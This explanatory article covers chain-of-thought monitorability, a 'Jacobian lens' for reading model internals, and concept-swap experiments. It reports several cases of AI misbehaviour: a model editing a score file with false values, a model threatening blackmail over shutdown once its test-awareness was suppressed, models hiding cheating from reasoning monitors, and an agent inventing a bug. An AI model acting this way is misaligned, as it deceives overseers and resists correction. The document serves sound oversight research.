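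OpenAI has measured what it calls *monitorability*, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. This is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit many small influences and still reveal that fact. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they had only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI then used did not appear to reduce monitorability much. Developers cannot assume this will hold for later models or more training.

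### Reading and changing what is inside

The hint experiments changed what the model read, but researchers can also change what it has worked out for itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and later layers read and modify that list. The numbers have no labels. To find out what they represent, Gurnee and colleagues asked which words a given list would make the model more likely to produce, now or later. They measured how a small change to the list at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, and averaged this over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers $J_\ell$. For a list $h$, their "Jacobian lens" then calculates

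$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\bigr).$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning its final list into a score for each token, and the other two operations rescale the numbers. The result is a readable ranking of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The readout from the middle layers includes the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

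The readout alone doesn't show that the model used "spider" to reach its answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. The researchers therefore swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant". If the columns of $V$ are the two patterns and $c$ records how much of each is present, the new list is

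$$h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If $h$ contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it now contains 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest stays as it was. After the swap, the model answered "6".

On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" pattern might contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping "spider" had to happen at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

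The swaps failed fairly often. In another experiment, the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers in questions about them. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept appeared only faintly in the readout. The model may have done the computation elsewhere, or it may represent the concept in a form the lens does not detect.

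### A word can be present without being the reason

The most useful experiment for judging explanations used passages in Spanish. The researchers gave a model different tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question.

| Task | Was "Spanish" in the readout? | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | The model answers "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Victor Hugo replaces García Márquez |
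| Continue the passage | Yes | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | The model still detects it |

The results were similar across eight passages. In the last two tasks, someone who only read the words would have found "Spanish" and taken it for the reason the model wrote in Spanish. The swap shows that the model relied on something else. A readout can therefore accurately describe what the model represents without faithfully explaining what it did.

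A model can also use information that the readout doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right point, though no number appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

### How much of the model the lens covers

The patterns that the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers at any layer, but that share doesn't measure their importance. In a test on 90 questions with an unspoken step, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of that step into the part the lens can read and the much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the readable part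 fixed, the rate fell to 6%.

They also removed the strongest readable patterns throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The lens therefore covers a small part of the model that matters a great deal for some tasks, and it misses most of what the model does in others.

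The readouts are also mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens assigns one pattern to each token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear clearly at all. The readout is only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be on it without any sign of how the model relates them.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the external commentary, he expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He also expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, some because people misread the words.

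An example from Anthropic shows why the hypotheses need testing. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had the task of improving a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. The readout included "realistic" when the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model wanted the numbers to look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but the altered file is better evidence of the violation than either word.

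The lens was more informative in an invented scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test, which nobody could have learned from the behaviour alone.

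### Training on how the reasoning looks

When a chain of thought reveals that a model is taking a forbidden shortcut, developers can penalise that reasoning during training. But the penalty applies to mentioning the shortcut, so the model can avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Training favours whichever gets more reward.

The linear reward-inaction scheme shows the effect in miniature. Suppose a learner starts with three habits, each with a probability of one third. Honest work earns a reward half the time. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it never does, because of the penalty, and taking it without a mention always does. If $r_i$ is the chance of a reward for habit $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average over all three, the expected change in its probability on the next turn is

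$$\Delta p_i = a\,p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The average here is 0.5. With $a = 0.1$, the probability of the open shortcut falls by about 1.7 percentage points, and the probability of the silent one rises by the same amount. The probability of honest work doesn't change at first, but it starts to fall on later turns because the silent shortcut raises the average. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the learner was improving.

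In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a model under strong pressure to produce acceptable reasoning continued to cheat on programming tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. They recommended that developers avoid putting such pressure on the chain of thought.

In practice, this means hiding the reasoning from the graders, the people or programs whose scores guide training. They judge only the answer or the finished work. A separate monitor can read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts aren't used as rewards or penalties. This removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but some indirect pressure may remain, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and habits trained into one may carry over to the other.

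Reasoning that nobody has trained to be presentable may contain things a company does not want to publish. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave this as one reason for showing users a summary instead. The summary is an explanation made afterwards, so users have to trust that it matches reasoning they cannot read.

Training a model on its words doesn't always make them less informative. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its conduct, but never on the conduct. They then tested it on cases where an agent had failed to find a bug in a program and had made one up. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the made-up bug as real), its reports' average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody asked it to reflect.

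After this training, words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared more often in the readouts. The researchers suppressed these words to test whether they affected the model's behaviour, and the score rose again to 0.22. In the untrained model, suppressing the same patterns made no difference. This is good evidence that the new words were among the reasons for the new behaviour. The result was less clear in a second test, where the model had a hidden instruction to deceive its user. Suppressing the words raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

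### What an inspector can conclude

Suppose a recruiting program lets an applicant's sex influence 10% of its decisions. It admits this in a quarter of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints, and never claims it falsely. An admission then proves a violation. If the program's reasoning contains no admission, the probability that sex influenced the decision is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%.$$

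The inspector started at 10%, so they have learned very little from the clean reasoning. Real admissions and readouts can also be wrong, but an inspector who finds a suspicious one can check it by changing the factor and running the decision again. No similar check exists for a factor nobody has thought of. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could help people monitor models, but they do not claim it would reveal every sophisticated plan.

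An inspector can also ignore the program's explanations and compare its decisions on similar inputs, as the investigator program of Aler Tubella and colleagues does. The inspector must first decide which inputs count as similar. If two applications differ only in the box for the applicant's sex, the program may still infer the applicant's sex from a first name or a girls' school, and the comparison will not reveal this.

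If changing the applicant's sex changes the verdict, the firm has found a violation, whatever reason the program gave. If the inspector makes this change in 300 randomly chosen applications and no verdict changes, the verdict could still depend on sex in up to about 1% of similar cases.
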